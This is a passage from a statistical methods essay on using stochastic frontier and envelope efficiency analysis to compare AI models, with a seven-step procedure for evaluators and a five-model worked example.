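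The estimates for single models are worse than the average suggests. In a typical sample of this kind, a model that scored 46% gets an estimated inefficiency of 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.9. The interval excludes the true value, which is zero. A model that scored 54% gets an estimate of about 1 point. In roughly one sample in 25, the skewness is stronger than half-normal inefficiency can produce, and the calculation sets the noise to zero, which is also what an envelope assumes.

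Averaged over all samples, the composed-error model overstates inefficiency by about 1.3 points, compared with about 4.4 for the envelope. The composed-error model does better here, but a reader who sees only one sample can't tell which half it came from.

Entering the true noise into the calculation doesn't solve the problem with only ten models. In 44% of samples, chance alone makes the ten scores vary more than the noise predicts, and the calculation then typically gives an average inefficiency of about 2 points. A significance test helps more. The excess is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the ten scores reaches 4.0 points, compared with the expected 2.9. Below that, an evaluator has no good evidence that the ten models differ.

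### A procedure for evaluators

*Frontier and Efficiency Analysis* notes that practitioners increasingly run both methods and compare the rankings. For AI models, the comparison is useful only after the evaluator has measured the noise, as the manufacturing data show.

1. **Fix the inputs.** The evaluator chooses the resource and its unit, the harness, the number of attempts and the list of models before looking at any efficiencies. If the input is training compute, the evaluator also records how uncertain each figure is.
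2. **Measure the noise.** Several runs of each configuration give the variation between runs, and the formula for the draw of questions gives the total error of a single run. The evaluator then tests whether models with similar inputs differ by more than this noise. If they don't, the analysis stops here.
3. **Fit both frontiers.** The stochastic frontier takes the measured noise as a minimum, and an extra term covers whatever reruns miss. The envelope should match the input. A free disposal hull suits training compute, and non-increasing returns suit the cost of a test run.
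4. **Repeat the analysis on simulated models that are all equally efficient.** This gives the amount of inefficiency that the procedure finds when there is none.
5. **Compare the rankings pair by pair.** An overall correlation can hide a reversal among the top models.
6. **Report intervals.** Resampling the questions and refitting both frontiers each time gives an interval for every efficiency, although it doesn't remove the upward bias of the envelope.
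7. **Withhold the order of any pair on which the two methods disagree**, and of any pair whose gap is within the noise.

Ignatov's work illustrates why the fourth step is necessary. A simple check of one theoretical bound found violations on 89 of the 117 published frontiers. The same check found an average of 100.3 violations in sets of 117 simulated frontiers that satisfied the bound by construction, so the 89 violations were not evidence against the bound.

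The last step reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the simulations with λ = 1 and 200 units, the stochastic frontier ordered 73% of pairs correctly and the envelope 71%. If their mistakes were independent, the pairs on which the two methods agree would be ordered correctly 87% of the time. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 72%. The true figure is probably closer to 72%, because both methods use the same noisy scores.

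According to Badunenko and colleagues, Germany's energy regulator estimates the efficiency of each electricity and gas network operator with both methods and uses the higher value. This protects companies from being penalized for bad luck, which makes sense when a low value costs them money. The rule suits a published comparison of AI models less well, because an envelope already rates several models at 1.00 by default, and taking the higher value would make nearly every model look efficient.

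In the five-model example, E has an efficiency of 0.80 on the free disposal hull and the other four models tie at 1.00. StoNED's fitted curve also puts E last, but it ranks B and C first and A and D next. On the hull, A is efficient by default because it is the cheapest model, and D because it has the highest score, so E's position relative to them means little. The comparison between E and B is solid because B costs less and scores 10 points higher. With 300 questions, that lead is about 2.5 standard errors even if the two models took separate tests. Under the procedure, an evaluator would report that E is less efficient than B and would not rank A, B, C and D.
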